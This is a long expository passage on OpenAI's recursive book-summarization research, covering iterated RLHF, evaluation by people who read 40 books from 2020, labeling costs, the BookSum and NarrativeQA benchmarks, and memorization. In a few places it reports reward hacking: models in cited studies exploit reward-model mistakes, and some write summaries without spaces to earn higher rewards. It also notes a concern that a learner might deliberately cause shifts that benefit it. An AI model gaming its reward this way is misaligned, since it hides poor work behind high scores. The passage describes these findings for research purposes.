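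In the book project, the shift happened because the model took its own summaries as input. Suppose that version 1 writes leaf summaries, and the team trains version 2 to combine them. When version 2 summarizes a new book, it writes its own leaf summaries, which may be shorter, more detailed or different in style. Version 2 must then combine summaries unlike those it was trained on. If the team trains version 3 on the new summaries, version 3's own summaries will differ again.

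The shift affects the previous context of leaf passages but not their text, which comes from the book. It grows toward the end of the book and especially toward the top of the tree, where the input depends on more of the model's earlier output. Training the lower levels first reduces the shift, because the model's leaf summaries change less once they are good.

During reinforcement learning, the model also trained on some of its own new output by writing several neighboring summaries in a row and then combining them. But when those summaries were above the leaf level, their inputs came from trees the team had built in advance, sometimes with older models.

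Wu and colleagues did not measure the shift systematically, but they observed that further training on leaf tasks generally led to better ratings at height 1. The benefit of better leaf summaries seems to have outweighed any harm from their unfamiliarity, at least at that level.

Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned that a system might learn to cause such a shift because it benefits from the result. They note that a learner rewarded only for its present step has no incentive to do this, since the benefit comes later. The book project rewarded each step separately, so its model had no incentive to cause the shift, which was an unwanted side effect of training.

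### Why each round started again

The team repeated the cycle of comparisons, reward modeling and reinforcement learning many times. They considered starting each round from the previous round's summarizer and measuring the KL penalty from it. But repeated reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied. At one point, the model strongly favored summaries that began "[X] reflects", where X is a name.

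Such a habit can grow partly because of the reward formula. If the previous round's model replaces π^SFT, the penalty measures only the drift since that round. A model that already tends to begin with "reflects" is not penalized for continuing to do so, and can move further in the same direction. Wu and colleagues therefore always started reinforcement learning from the most recent model trained on demonstrations, and measured the penalty from it. They noted that the question needed more investigation.

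A later experiment supports their choice. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a model that followed written instructions. Restarting each round from the demonstration-trained model was the most reliable approach. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, it exploited the reward model's mistakes in the first two rounds and did not recover, and its output became less varied.

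Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of reusing old data. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round led to better results than those trained only on the latest comparisons, which supports the book project's practice of keeping all its data. However, the model they trained with these reward models had only 410 million parameters, and they used a larger reward model in place of human labelers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the training method than about how people's judgments change over many rounds.

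## Ratings by people who had read the whole book

During training, labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had received, so they couldn't judge whether the final summary was true of the book. To test this, Wu and colleagues paid labelers to read entire books and then rate summaries of them.

### Forty books from 2020

The team used the 40 most popular books published in 2020, according to the book-review site Goodreads at the time. These books were too recent to be in GPT-3's original training data, so the model could not have memorized them. The list included thrillers, fantasy, romance, historical novels and six works of nonfiction. A few belonged to established series, so the training data may have included some of their characters. *Midnight Sun*, for example, retells *Twilight*.

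Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it. Each then rated the other's summary and a set of model summaries from 1 to 7, overall and for accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction. Each reading took more than 12 hours, and each summary took another hour or more to write. The reading and writing took over 1,000 hours in total, excluding the ratings.

The model summaries came from GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team trained each size in three ways: behavioral cloning on the full tree, reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each model summarized every book three times, dividing the text differently each time. The models trained by behavioral cloning did this at three temperature settings, producing nine summaries of each book per size. Each book had at least 30 model summaries.

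The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If each reader independently picks the better summary with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 80% agreement implies that each reader is right about 89% of the time. Labelers and researchers agreed about as often on short Reddit posts. Some of the book comparisons must have been easy, though, because the summaries ranged from readable accounts of the plot to a single repeated sentence.

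### The scores

More than 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. OpenAI describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. Almost all of the rest, nearly four-fifths of the total, must have scored 4 or lower. On average, the human summaries were significantly better, and Wu and colleagues describe their models as "still far from human performance". Among the 175-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning beat behavioral cloning, and training on the first subtree worked about as well as training on the full tree.

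Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries for any single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because a whole-book score reflects the errors from every level. The drop gives only a rough idea of how much the training judgments overlooked, since someone who has spent 12 hours with a novel may also expect more from a summary of it.

The results section gives the 5% figure as a share of summaries (over 5%), while the abstract reports that the model matched the quality of human-written summaries for about 5% of books. The best model wrote three summaries for each of the 40 books, or 120 in total. Five percent of the summaries is six, which could come from anywhere between two and six books, while five percent of the books is two. The two statements agree only if nearly all the high scores went to the same two books.

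Whether the 5% refers to summaries or to books would matter to someone using the system. If 5% of summaries are good, running the system again with the text cut in different places might produce a good summary for many books. If the model does well on only 5% of books, running it again won't help with the other 95%. OpenAI's announcement says that the model achieved a 6 "5% of the time", which fits the results section better. A score of 6 doesn't guarantee that a summary is as good as the human ones for the same book.

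### *Dear Edward* and *In an Instant*

The paper's appendix gives one model summary for each overall score from 2 to 6. For each score, the team picked a random book whose summary by the 175-billion-parameter model trained on the first subtree had received that score. They printed that summary next to the better of the two human summaries and a random summary from the behavioral cloning (BC) model of the same size.

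These are the ratings for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples, with "RL" for the model trained by reinforcement learning:

| Book and summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage | Coherence | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dear Edward*, best human | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| *Dear Edward*, RL | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| *Dear Edward*, BC | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
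| *In an Instant*, best human | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| *In an Instant*, RL | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| *In an Instant*, BC | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

*Dear Edward*, by Ann Napolitano, is about a twelve-year-old boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. The RL summary follows the main events of his life after the crash. Edward goes to live with his aunt and uncle, receives a large sum of money, decides to give it away, and visits the crash site with his friend Shay. The summary leaves out the other half of the book, which takes place on the plane and introduces several passengers. It also says that Edward receives a letter about the money from Mark, a passenger who died in the crash. According to the human summary, the money came from Mark's brother. Despite this noticeable mistake, readers gave the RL summary a high accuracy score of 6.0.

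The BC summary of the same book correctly identifies Edward as the only survivor, then repeats a sentence about why he is famous until the summary ends. It scored 2.5 for accuracy, although the little it says seems to be true. The readers' overall impression may have affected their ratings on the separate criteria.

*In an Instant*, by Suzanne Redfearn, is narrated by Finn Miller, who dies in a road accident and watches her family and friends try to survive in the snow and then live with what happened. Her brother Oz also dies, and her best friend, Maureen, helps to expose the family friend responsible for his death. The RL summary never mentions Finn. It says that the crash killed Mo, apparently Maureen, and then that Mo notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. It also describes Oz as the brother of Vance, who in the book is the boyfriend of Finn's sister. Oz's death appears only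 as a missing body, and the summary doesn't suggest that anyone was to blame.

This summary scored 3.0 for coherence, twice its accuracy score. Someone who hadn't read the novel might find it a little disjointed but would have no reason to doubt its account of who died. Both model summaries beat the human one on abstraction but scored about four points lower overall. For this book, at least, readers cared much more about getting the story right than about describing its larger themes.

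The best human summaries of the five example books scored between 5.7 and 7.0 overall. The lowest score was for Brit Bennett's *The Vanishing Half*, where a model summary that scored 6 would have beaten the best human one. For *Dear Edward*, a 6 was below the best human score.

### Fiction and nonfiction

Wu and colleagues expected narrative fiction to be the hardest kind of book to summarize, and the ratings fit that expectation. When they ranked the 40 books by the average score of each book's model summaries, the six nonfiction books came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. The second-place book, Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, was the only one that the labelers judged to have no narrative. It ranked that high even though labelers had been told to skip such books when collecting training data.

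If the ranking were random, the six nonfiction books would place this high or higher only about once in 43,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the nonfiction books differed from the novels in other ways too. Three of the six were memoirs by well-known people, including Barack Obama, and another was Erik Larson's history of Winston Churchill during the Blitz. GPT-3's original training data included text about Obama and Churchill, but nothing about most of the novels' characters. Each book also had its own pair of readers, so a few generous raters could have raised the scores of several nonfiction books. Wu and colleagues say the result is not strong evidence, though it agrees with what labelers told them about the difficulty of fiction.

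Six popular books can't represent nonfiction in general. A memoir often follows one person's life in order, which suits a method that summarizes a text from beginning to end. The result might not hold for a philosophical argument or a technical manual.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the evaluation

The human summaries set a higher standard than those in the Reddit project. That project compared the models' summaries with ones that people had added to their own posts, and Wu and colleagues describe those human summaries as often poor. The labelers who summarized the books knew the rating criteria and had just read the whole book. This may partly explain why the models' summaries beat the human ones for Reddit posts but not for books.

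More recent work also suggests that the choice of human summaries matters. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared five 2026 models with human reference summaries from five datasets, which included very long documents. Annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced the existing references with newly written ones, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

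Paid labelers spent about an hour writing each human summary used for comparison. A literary critic or an experienced editor might have done better. The labelers also rated summaries just after writing their own, so they may have favored those that emphasized the same parts of the book. They could probably also tell the human summary from the 30 or so written by models, which had obvious patterns and faults.

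In an online discussion of OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, a commenter raised the related objection that the final evaluation seemed to rely on the same labelers who had supplied the preferences for training. If labelers share a taste for a certain style, a model can learn that style and earn high marks for it. The book evaluation also used the project's labelers, so it has the same weakness. But reading the whole book gave them information that no one had during training, and a familiar style wouldn't keep them from noticing that a summary had the wrong character die.

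Each book had only two readers. The decimals in the published scores suggest that each model score is an average of two ratings. (The human scores fall on thirds, which suggests three ratings, although the paper describes only one other reader for each book.) A one-point change in one reader's rating would therefore move a model's score by half a point, so scores for individual books are rough. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they cover all 40 books. To calculate the uncertainty, Wu and colleagues averaged the ratings for each book and then measured the variation across books. This avoids treating dozens of ratings by the same two people as independent evidence.

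Few later studies could pay for as much reading. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) saved time by hiring people who had already read a recent book for pleasure. These annotators checked summaries of 26 books claim by claim, which took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book. Only two of the books had a second reader, and the paired readers agreed on 91% of the 115 claims they both checked. Checking each claim gives more precise information than a score from 1 to 7 because it shows which statements are false. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) had human annotators check summaries of only one book because paying several people to read more would have cost too much.

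In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four annotators read only the summaries of 100 recent books and mark anything that confused them. This avoided the work of reading the books, and each summary took about half an hour. The method can find a character who appears without introduction or a sudden jump in the plot, but it would miss most of the errors in the summary of *In an Instant*. Chang and colleagues did not directly evaluate whether the summaries were faithful to the books.

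The 40 books in the 2021 evaluation were all popular with English-speaking readers, and most were recent commercial novels with strong plots. The ratings therefore give little evidence about summaries of older prose, experimental fiction or books with little plot.

Wu and colleagues used the whole-book ratings to evaluate the models and did not train on them. The models therefore could not learn to exploit these readers' judgments, which makes the ratings more trustworthy than the reward model's scores. However, the team chose the temperature for the BC models after seeing their whole-book scores, which may have made those models look slightly better than they were. The team accepted this because they did not want to understate the quality of the models they were trying to beat.

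Keeping the ratings out of training also meant that the readers' discoveries could not improve the models.

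## Experiments comparing training methods and human time

In the whole-book ratings, reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage over behavioral cloning at 6 billion parameters than at 175 billion. But the reinforcement-learning models had also learned from significantly more data, so those ratings can't show whether comparisons are more useful than demonstrations. The Reddit project didn't answer this question either, since careful demonstrations might have closed much of the gap there. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which the same trained labelers supplied both kinds of data.

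### Equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons

The experiment used the 6-billion-parameter model and only the first leaves, the passages at the start of each book, because labelers can judge those summaries in minutes. The team trained three models by behavioral cloning, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. Labelers then compared summaries from the 5,000- and 10,000-demonstration models. For each of these two models, the team collected about as many comparisons as the model had demonstrations, trained a reward model on them, and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

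Training on 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With 20,000 labels in total, the mixture was significantly better than demonstrations alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that once the summarizer has passed a certain level of quality, collecting comparisons is a better use of labeling effort than collecting more demonstrations.

This is surprising because a comparison gives at most one bit of information (which of two summaries is better), while a written summary may contain thousands. A likely explanation is that another demonstration adds little new information for a model already trained on 10,000. A comparison concerns two summaries the model wrote, so it bears directly on the mistakes the model still makes.

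The experiment covers one model size, two amounts of data and the easiest level of the tree. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling the labels, which doesn't capture how much the results would change if they repeated the training. The design may also understate the value of comparisons, because the experiment's models went through only one round of reinforcement learning, while the project's main models went through many.

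*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) later supported the same conclusion. It divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference data, on four tasks that included summarizing Reddit posts. Demonstrations alone worked best below 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference data helped. On summarization, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. Using no demonstrations hurt performance.

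Preference data became worthwhile at a much lower point than in the book project, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. For summarization, Raghavendra and colleagues used Reddit users' own summaries as demonstrations. These are the weak kind that the book project had set out to avoid, and using them favors preference data. The researchers also trained the summarizer directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o judge the results.

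### Minutes per label

The same number of labels can take different amounts of work, depending on their type. Wu and colleagues timed their labelers and estimated that they took 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

| Kind of label | Reading | Writing or comparing | Minutes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
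| Comparison, one per reading | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Comparison, three per reading | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

If a labeler reread the passage for every comparison, a comparison would take about 40% less time than a demonstration. Judging three pairs after one reading would make each comparison 2.8 times as fast as a demonstration. In practice, labelers took 1.8 minutes per comparison, 3.6 times as fast as a demonstration. One reason for the extra speed may be that the three pairs involved only three summaries instead of six.

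Three comparisons among the same three summaries also give less information than three unrelated comparisons, because a labeler who prefers summary A to B and B to C has in effect already chosen between A and C. Three summaries have six possible rankings, so ranking them gives log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, while three unrelated comparisons could give 3. Allowing for this lowers the advantage from 3.6 to about 3.1. The team briefly tried to save time on demonstrations in the same way, but labelers who wrote several summaries of one passage in a row tended to write nearly the same summary each time.

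The timings make it possible to estimate the labor behind the models in the experiment, using 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 for a comparison:

| Training data | Labeler hours | Result on first leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | About equal to the row below |
| 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 692 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | Worse than the row below |
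| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | Significantly better than the row above |

Both mixtures take 36% less time than the same number of demonstrations. The difference is larger for a team that already has 10,000 demonstrations and wants to improve its model. Another 10,000 demonstrations would take 1,083 hours, while 10,000 comparisons would take 300 hours and produce a better model.

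Much of this saving depends on collecting several comparisons per reading. Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices from other projects in which a human demonstration cost one to two times as much as a preference judgment. The book project's ratio would have been 1.6, also in that range, if labelers had made only one comparison per passage.

Labeler hours are also only part of the cost. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model and many rounds of generating and scoring text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports that such training programs typically hold three or four models in memory at once. Behavioral cloning needs much less computation, so a team with cheap labelers and expensive computers might reasonably prefer demonstrations.

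### The cost of labeling whole books

Tasks higher in the tree took somewhat longer than leaf tasks, but not in proportion to the amount of the book they covered. A demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. OpenAI attributes the time saved to labelers reading lower-level summaries instead of the source text. Labelers would need 32 minutes to read the 13 passages that a height 1 task can cover, but at most 7 minutes to read the summaries of those passages. For the final summary, they read a few hundred words instead of a whole novel.

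Reading a novel and summarizing it directly took a labeler more than 13 hours, at least 52 times as long as a 15-minute task, which accounts for the fiftyfold estimate. Wu and colleagues collected up to about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons for their whole-book models, and they estimated that the same labor would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. The true number would probably have been lower, since many of the labels were comparisons that took less than 15 minutes each.

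The fiftyfold figure is based on a new reading for every label. In the whole-book evaluation, 12 hours of reading supported at least 30 ratings, or about 24 minutes of reading per rating. Training on such ratings would take far less than fifty times as much human time per label, but 30 ratings of one book are less useful for training a model than ratings of 30 books. The team also considered asking each reader for several summaries, but found it hard to get ones that were really different.

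Decomposition also doesn't save time if people write every summary for a book themselves. At 6.5 minutes for each of about 200 leaf tasks and 10 minutes for each of 24 composition tasks, this would take about 26 hours, twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it directly. The method saves time because models write most of the summaries and labelers work on only a small sample of the tasks.

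Wu and colleagues never trained an end-to-end model, which would learn to summarize books directly from whole-book summaries. The fiftyfold estimate therefore covers only the human time needed to produce labels, and doesn't show that the quicker labels lead to better summaries.

The team thought an end-to-end model would probably have been infeasible with simple methods. The context window was limited, and a model would have had to work out from one short summary which parts of a very long text mattered. The memory problem has since eased. *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025) describes a way to train existing summarization models on entire documents, including books, and reports better book summaries as a result. That work addresses training memory, not human feedback, so it doesn't show whether 2,000 whole-book summaries would have taught a model more than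 100,000 smaller judgments.

### Training on the opening of each book

Models trained only on the first subtree, which covers just the openings of novels and includes no task above height 1, did about as well in the whole-book ratings as models trained on the full tree. The team could therefore have saved even more labor by training only on the first subtree.

The full-tree models had the first-subtree data plus labels from the rest of the book, but the extra labels brought no measurable gain in the final ratings. The similarity of the tasks helps explain this, since combining eight summaries at height 2 is much like combining a dozen at height 1. The ratings covered only 40 books, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

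The result is encouraging for training summarizers cheaply, but less so as a test of scalable oversight. In the full-tree stage, labelers judged summaries of long stretches of a book without having read them, which was the kind of supervision the project was meant to test. The first-subtree models had only a little of this supervision, at height 1, but still matched the others. The experiment therefore shows that skills learned on small tasks transfer to larger ones, but gives little evidence that human judgments of the larger tasks added anything.

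The best 175-billion-parameter full-tree model was better than the best first-subtree model at tasks higher in the tree and worse at lower ones. These differences roughly canceled out in the final summaries.

### The decline of the last full-tree model

Training on still more full-tree data made the final 175-billion-parameter model noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had already seen the drop in ratings of individual tasks, and decided before the whole-book evaluation to use the earlier model for their other results. They still included the final model in the published comparison and offered several possible explanations for the drop.

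Poor tuning is one possible reason the model got worse. Reinforcement learning depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The team chose these only roughly for the largest models because every trial was expensive. The earlier 175-billion-parameter models also had little tuning, though, and they did well. Poor settings could have limited the benefit of the new data, but something else must have changed to make the model worse.

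Tasks high in the tree may also have produced bad training data. Labelers agreed less often about incoherent inputs, so if the team moved up the tree too early, many of the new comparisons would have been close to noise. This could explain why full-tree training helped so little. It is a less convincing explanation for the decline, because the last model was worse at every height, including the leaves, where the passage comes straight from the book.

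The balance of tasks is another possible explanation, because leaf tasks made up a much smaller share of the training in full-tree reinforcement learning than of the work itself. The best full-tree model's weakness on lower tasks fits this explanation well. The last model doesn't fit it, because training on higher tasks at the expense of leaf tasks should at least have improved performance on the higher ones.

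Wu and colleagues note that the idea could still be right. The last model may have been better at higher-level tasks but appeared worse because the summaries from its own lower levels were worse or unfamiliar. Giving the old and new models identical lower-level summaries to combine would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The team first suspected that either the demonstration-trained model or the reward model had deteriorated. They checked both on lower-level tasks and found no significant loss of accuracy compared with models trained only on first subtrees. They concluded that the problem was probably elsewhere in the reinforcement learning, but acknowledged that the reward model might still generalize worse during training.

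Later research gives some reason to take that last possibility more seriously. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the preferences reversed. They treated each in turn as the true standard and tested how well the others could replace it. More accurate reward models generally produced better language models, but the rank correlation after reinforcement learning was only 0.61, where 1 would mean accuracy predicted the order perfectly. Reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

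Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on which of two summaries scores higher. Learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, which they measure as the reward variance:

```
Var[r(x, y)] = E[ ( r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)] )² ]
```

Here r(x, y) is the score for summary y of text x, and E is the average over the summaries the model is likely to write. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two summaries. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, a variance of 0.25. Another has the same overall range of scores but gives these two only 0.05 and −0.05, a variance of 0.0025. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, so both are perfectly accurate on it.

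Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance, averaged across the training texts, to the power −1/3, so it is about 4.6 times as high when that average is a hundred times smaller. They also show that the same reward model can separate one language model's outputs well and another's poorly.

Each round restarted from a demonstration-trained model, so a round in which the model learned too slowly to make much progress would have produced a weaker summarizer than the round before. The team's accuracy checks would not have revealed this problem. Neither later paper studied the book models, so slow learning is only a possible explanation.

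Wu and colleagues also could not rule out a bug in the training code or bad luck in one run. Luck can matter a lot, as Huang and colleagues found when they reproduced OpenAI's Reddit work and trained each size of model four times with different random seeds. Two of their 1-billion-parameter models earned higher rewards than the others by exploiting the reward model. These two models wrote strings of words with no spaces between them, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

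Their larger models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, did not fail in this way, which makes the comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model uncertain. Newer training methods can also be much steadier. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on making such training predictable, three independent runs of one recipe differed by only about 0.02 in their estimated final performance. That recipe came from years of further work, and its tests included mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The book summarization paper does not report repeating its last run with a new random seed, which would have helped separate bad luck from a lasting fault.

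## Automatic tests, and what the model already knew

Most of the evidence so far comes from people's ratings, but Wu and colleagues also ran their models on two public tests that a computer can score, BookSum and NarrativeQA. No one has to spend another 12 hours reading a book to score these tests, and they allow comparison with systems built elsewhere. But both use well-known books or films that may have been in GPT-3's original training data, so a good score could come from memory instead of reading.

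### BookSum

*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) pairs public-domain novels, plays and stories with summaries from online study guides. The books average about 113,000 tokens and the summaries about 1,170. Wu and colleagues reported results on the 46 books in its test set.

Two scores compare a model's summary with the study guide's. ROUGE measures word overlap, and three versions of it are used here. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to represent each token's meaning as a list of numbers, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. ROUGE runs from 0 to 100 here, and BERTScore from −1 to 1.

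Neither score measures factual accuracy. If the reference is "Romeo kills Tybalt", the summary "Tybalt kills Romeo" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 100. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0, because the two sentences share no two-word sequence.

| System | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B, first subtree | 0.178 | 43.19 | 10.63 | 17.10 |
| 175B, full tree | 0.182 | 41.51 | 10.46 | 16.88 |
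| 6B, full tree | 0.125 | 36.79 | 7.22 | 14.84 |
| T5, fine-tuned on BookSum | 0.060 | 39.46 | 7.69 | 13.77 |
| Extractive oracle | 0.082 | 46.62 | 9.17 | 18.31 |

T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, was the strongest earlier system that wrote its own sentences. The extractive oracle copies the sentences from the book that score best against the reference summary, which a real system wouldn't have. The first-subtree model beat T5 by 3.7 points on ROUGE-1 and came within 3.4 points of the oracle. It beat the oracle on ROUGE-2 and scored more than twice as high as the oracle on BERTScore. A later version of the BookSum paper gives slightly different ROUGE-1 and BERTScore figures for T5 (39.87 and 0.074) and the oracle (46.30 and 0.076), but the order is the same.

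The final summaries were too short for this test because they were limited to 384 tokens, while the references averaged 1,170. Wu and colleagues instead joined the depth 1 summaries, one level below the final summary, and scored those, so BookSum tested every step of the method except the last.

The baseline was also weak. Kryściński and colleagues couldn't fit whole books into their models, so they had T5 summarize each paragraph separately and joined the summaries with the highest model confidence. This procedure didn't combine information from different parts of a book, and they described the experiments as groundwork. The book model's lead could come from combining summaries, from human feedback, or from being 16 times the size of T5.

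Kryściński and colleagues had doubts about the scores too. They called ROUGE inadequate for summaries that rephrase the source so heavily, and suggested that BERTScore might not suit long ones. In their revised results, a small network trained from scratch to copy sentences scored within about a point of T5 on ROUGE-1. They also hired people to rate the summaries, but didn't ask about the accuracy of whole-book summaries because checking it would have taken too long.

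BERTScore also tends to fall as summaries get longer. Wu and colleagues found only a slight effect, and their model kept its advantage after they controlled for length. A more serious problem is that the model's largest lead is on BERTScore, which may be less reliable than ROUGE. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) found that ROUGE agreed better with people's judgments of factual accuracy, because it picks up repeated names and places. But *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text scores, describes many studies in which such scores had little or no consistent relationship with human judgment.

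### NarrativeQA and the corrected claim

Another way to test a summary is to check whether it contains the answers to questions about the book. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduced questions meant to require an understanding of an entire book or movie script. The dataset covers 783 books and 789 scripts, with about 30 questions for each, according to *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021).

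The question writers worked from short Wikipedia summaries. *ReadTwice* (2021), a paper on a system for reading very long documents, notes that this encourages questions about widely separated parts of a story. This method probably also favors systems that answer from summaries, because a fact in Wikipedia's summary is likely to appear in other summaries of the same story.

Wu and colleagues gave their model's summaries to UnifiedQA, a separate question-answering model with 3 billion parameters. UnifiedQA never saw the original text, and neither model had any training on NarrativeQA for this test. They scored its answers by their overlap with human answers:

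| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Retriever and reader (Izacard and Grave, 2020) | 32.0 |
| ReadTwice | 23.3 |
| 175B first subtree, depth 1 summaries | 21.6 |
| 175B full tree, depth 1 summaries | 21.0 |
| 175B full tree, final summary | 18.5 |
| 6B full tree, depth 1 summaries | 17.0 |

OpenAI at first claimed a record on this test, but later added a footnote to its announcement saying it had amended the claim after learning of earlier work with better results. It now calls the results "competitive" in the announcement, although it still claims the state of the art in the abstract of the corrected paper. Even against ReadTwice, the book model scored lower on ROUGE-L, though it scored higher (10.5 to 7.0) on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the human answers.

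Izacard and Grave's system could search the text for passages relevant to each question, an important advantage over the book model, whose summaries were written before any question was asked. Those summaries could help with a question about the color of a coat only if that detail had been kept at every level. When UnifiedQA read the final summary, the score fell from 21.0 to 18.5, which gives an idea of how much useful detail the last step removed. Results also depended on the answering model, since smaller versions of UnifiedQA did substantially worse with the same summaries.

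In a separate trial on 100 questions, Wu and colleagues put the question into the prompt at every node of the tree, so that the model could look for relevant information from the first passage onward. This raised the number of correct answers from 10 to 29 (p < 0.01). The result suggests that the tree can carry a detail up from a single page if the model is given the question, and that a general summary often omits details needed later. Wu and colleagues also found texts that didn't match their questions, which can happen because NarrativeQA pairs the two by title.

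### Answering without the book

Part of that gain could also come from memory. The summarizer was a version of GPT-3, and repeating the question at about 200 nodes gives it many chances to recall the answer. When Wu and colleagues tried GPT-3 in place of UnifiedQA, it answered NarrativeQA's questions very well given a few examples of the task and no summary.

With that model, a high score would have been almost no evidence of the summaries' quality. UnifiedQA was a better choice because it did poorly when given an empty summary. But using it keeps memory out of only the answering step. GPT-3 could still add facts it remembered while writing the summaries, and UnifiedQA would then use them to answer questions.

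Wu and colleagues found direct evidence that the model used knowledge from outside the text it was summarizing. They replaced many of the characters' names in a copy of *Harry Potter* and had the model summarize it. Where the text said "you-know-who", the model wrote "Voldemort", even though that character now had a different name. In a *Star Wars* story, it identified Leia as Anakin Skywalker's daughter, which the passage didn't mention. In a summary of another novel, it replaced a fictional actor's name with a real actor's.

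These are individual examples, and Wu and colleagues don't estimate how often the model relied on memory. They acknowledge that BookSum may overlap with GPT-3's training data, but after inspecting the trees by hand, they judged that the summaries mostly reflected the text. The summaries at each level followed from those below, which is reasonable evidence that the model wasn't reciting a study guide from memory. It could still have read the passage and filled in gaps with memorized details, and the inspection is weaker evidence against that.

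For later models, the evidence of memorization is much stronger. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, removed the one name in each passage, and asked models to supply it. A person working from the passages alone got none right, and always guessing "Mary" would have been correct 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first *Harry Potter* book.

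GPT-4 guessed the right name an average of 24% of the time for a collection of novels published before 1923, but only 3% for bestsellers from 1924 to 2020. BookSum takes its books from the older, public-domain group, where memorization is worst. GPT-4's memory of famous books also affected its answers about other books. Its wrong guesses were about four times as likely to be names from books it had memorized as names from books it hadn't.

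The reference summaries have leaked as well. *BooookScore* (Chang et al.) reports that GPT-4 could complete several of BookSum's reference summaries from a short opening. This is a more serious problem than knowing the books, because a model that reproduces the reference gets a perfect score without summarizing anything. Newer models can memorize much of a famous book. *RECAP* (2025) recovered about 3,000 passages of the first *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, but was very unlikely to recover the exact text of books a model had not seen.

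*NexusSum* (2025) concluded that contamination was negligible for a Mistral model, because the model's summaries shared little exact wording with BookSum's references. The overlap was 2% for four-word sequences and 0.15% for eight-word sequences. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the model retold remembered plots in its own words. Researchers still use NarrativeQA. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), for example, tested models on 40 of its documents and scored the answers with ROUGE-L.

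### Summaries of famous books with and without the text

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well language models could summarize books from memory alone. It used 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, and two 2025 models that could take in a whole book at once, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition, the model received only the title and author and wrote a detailed plot summary. In the other, it received the full text without the title or author and was told not to use anything it already knew about the book.

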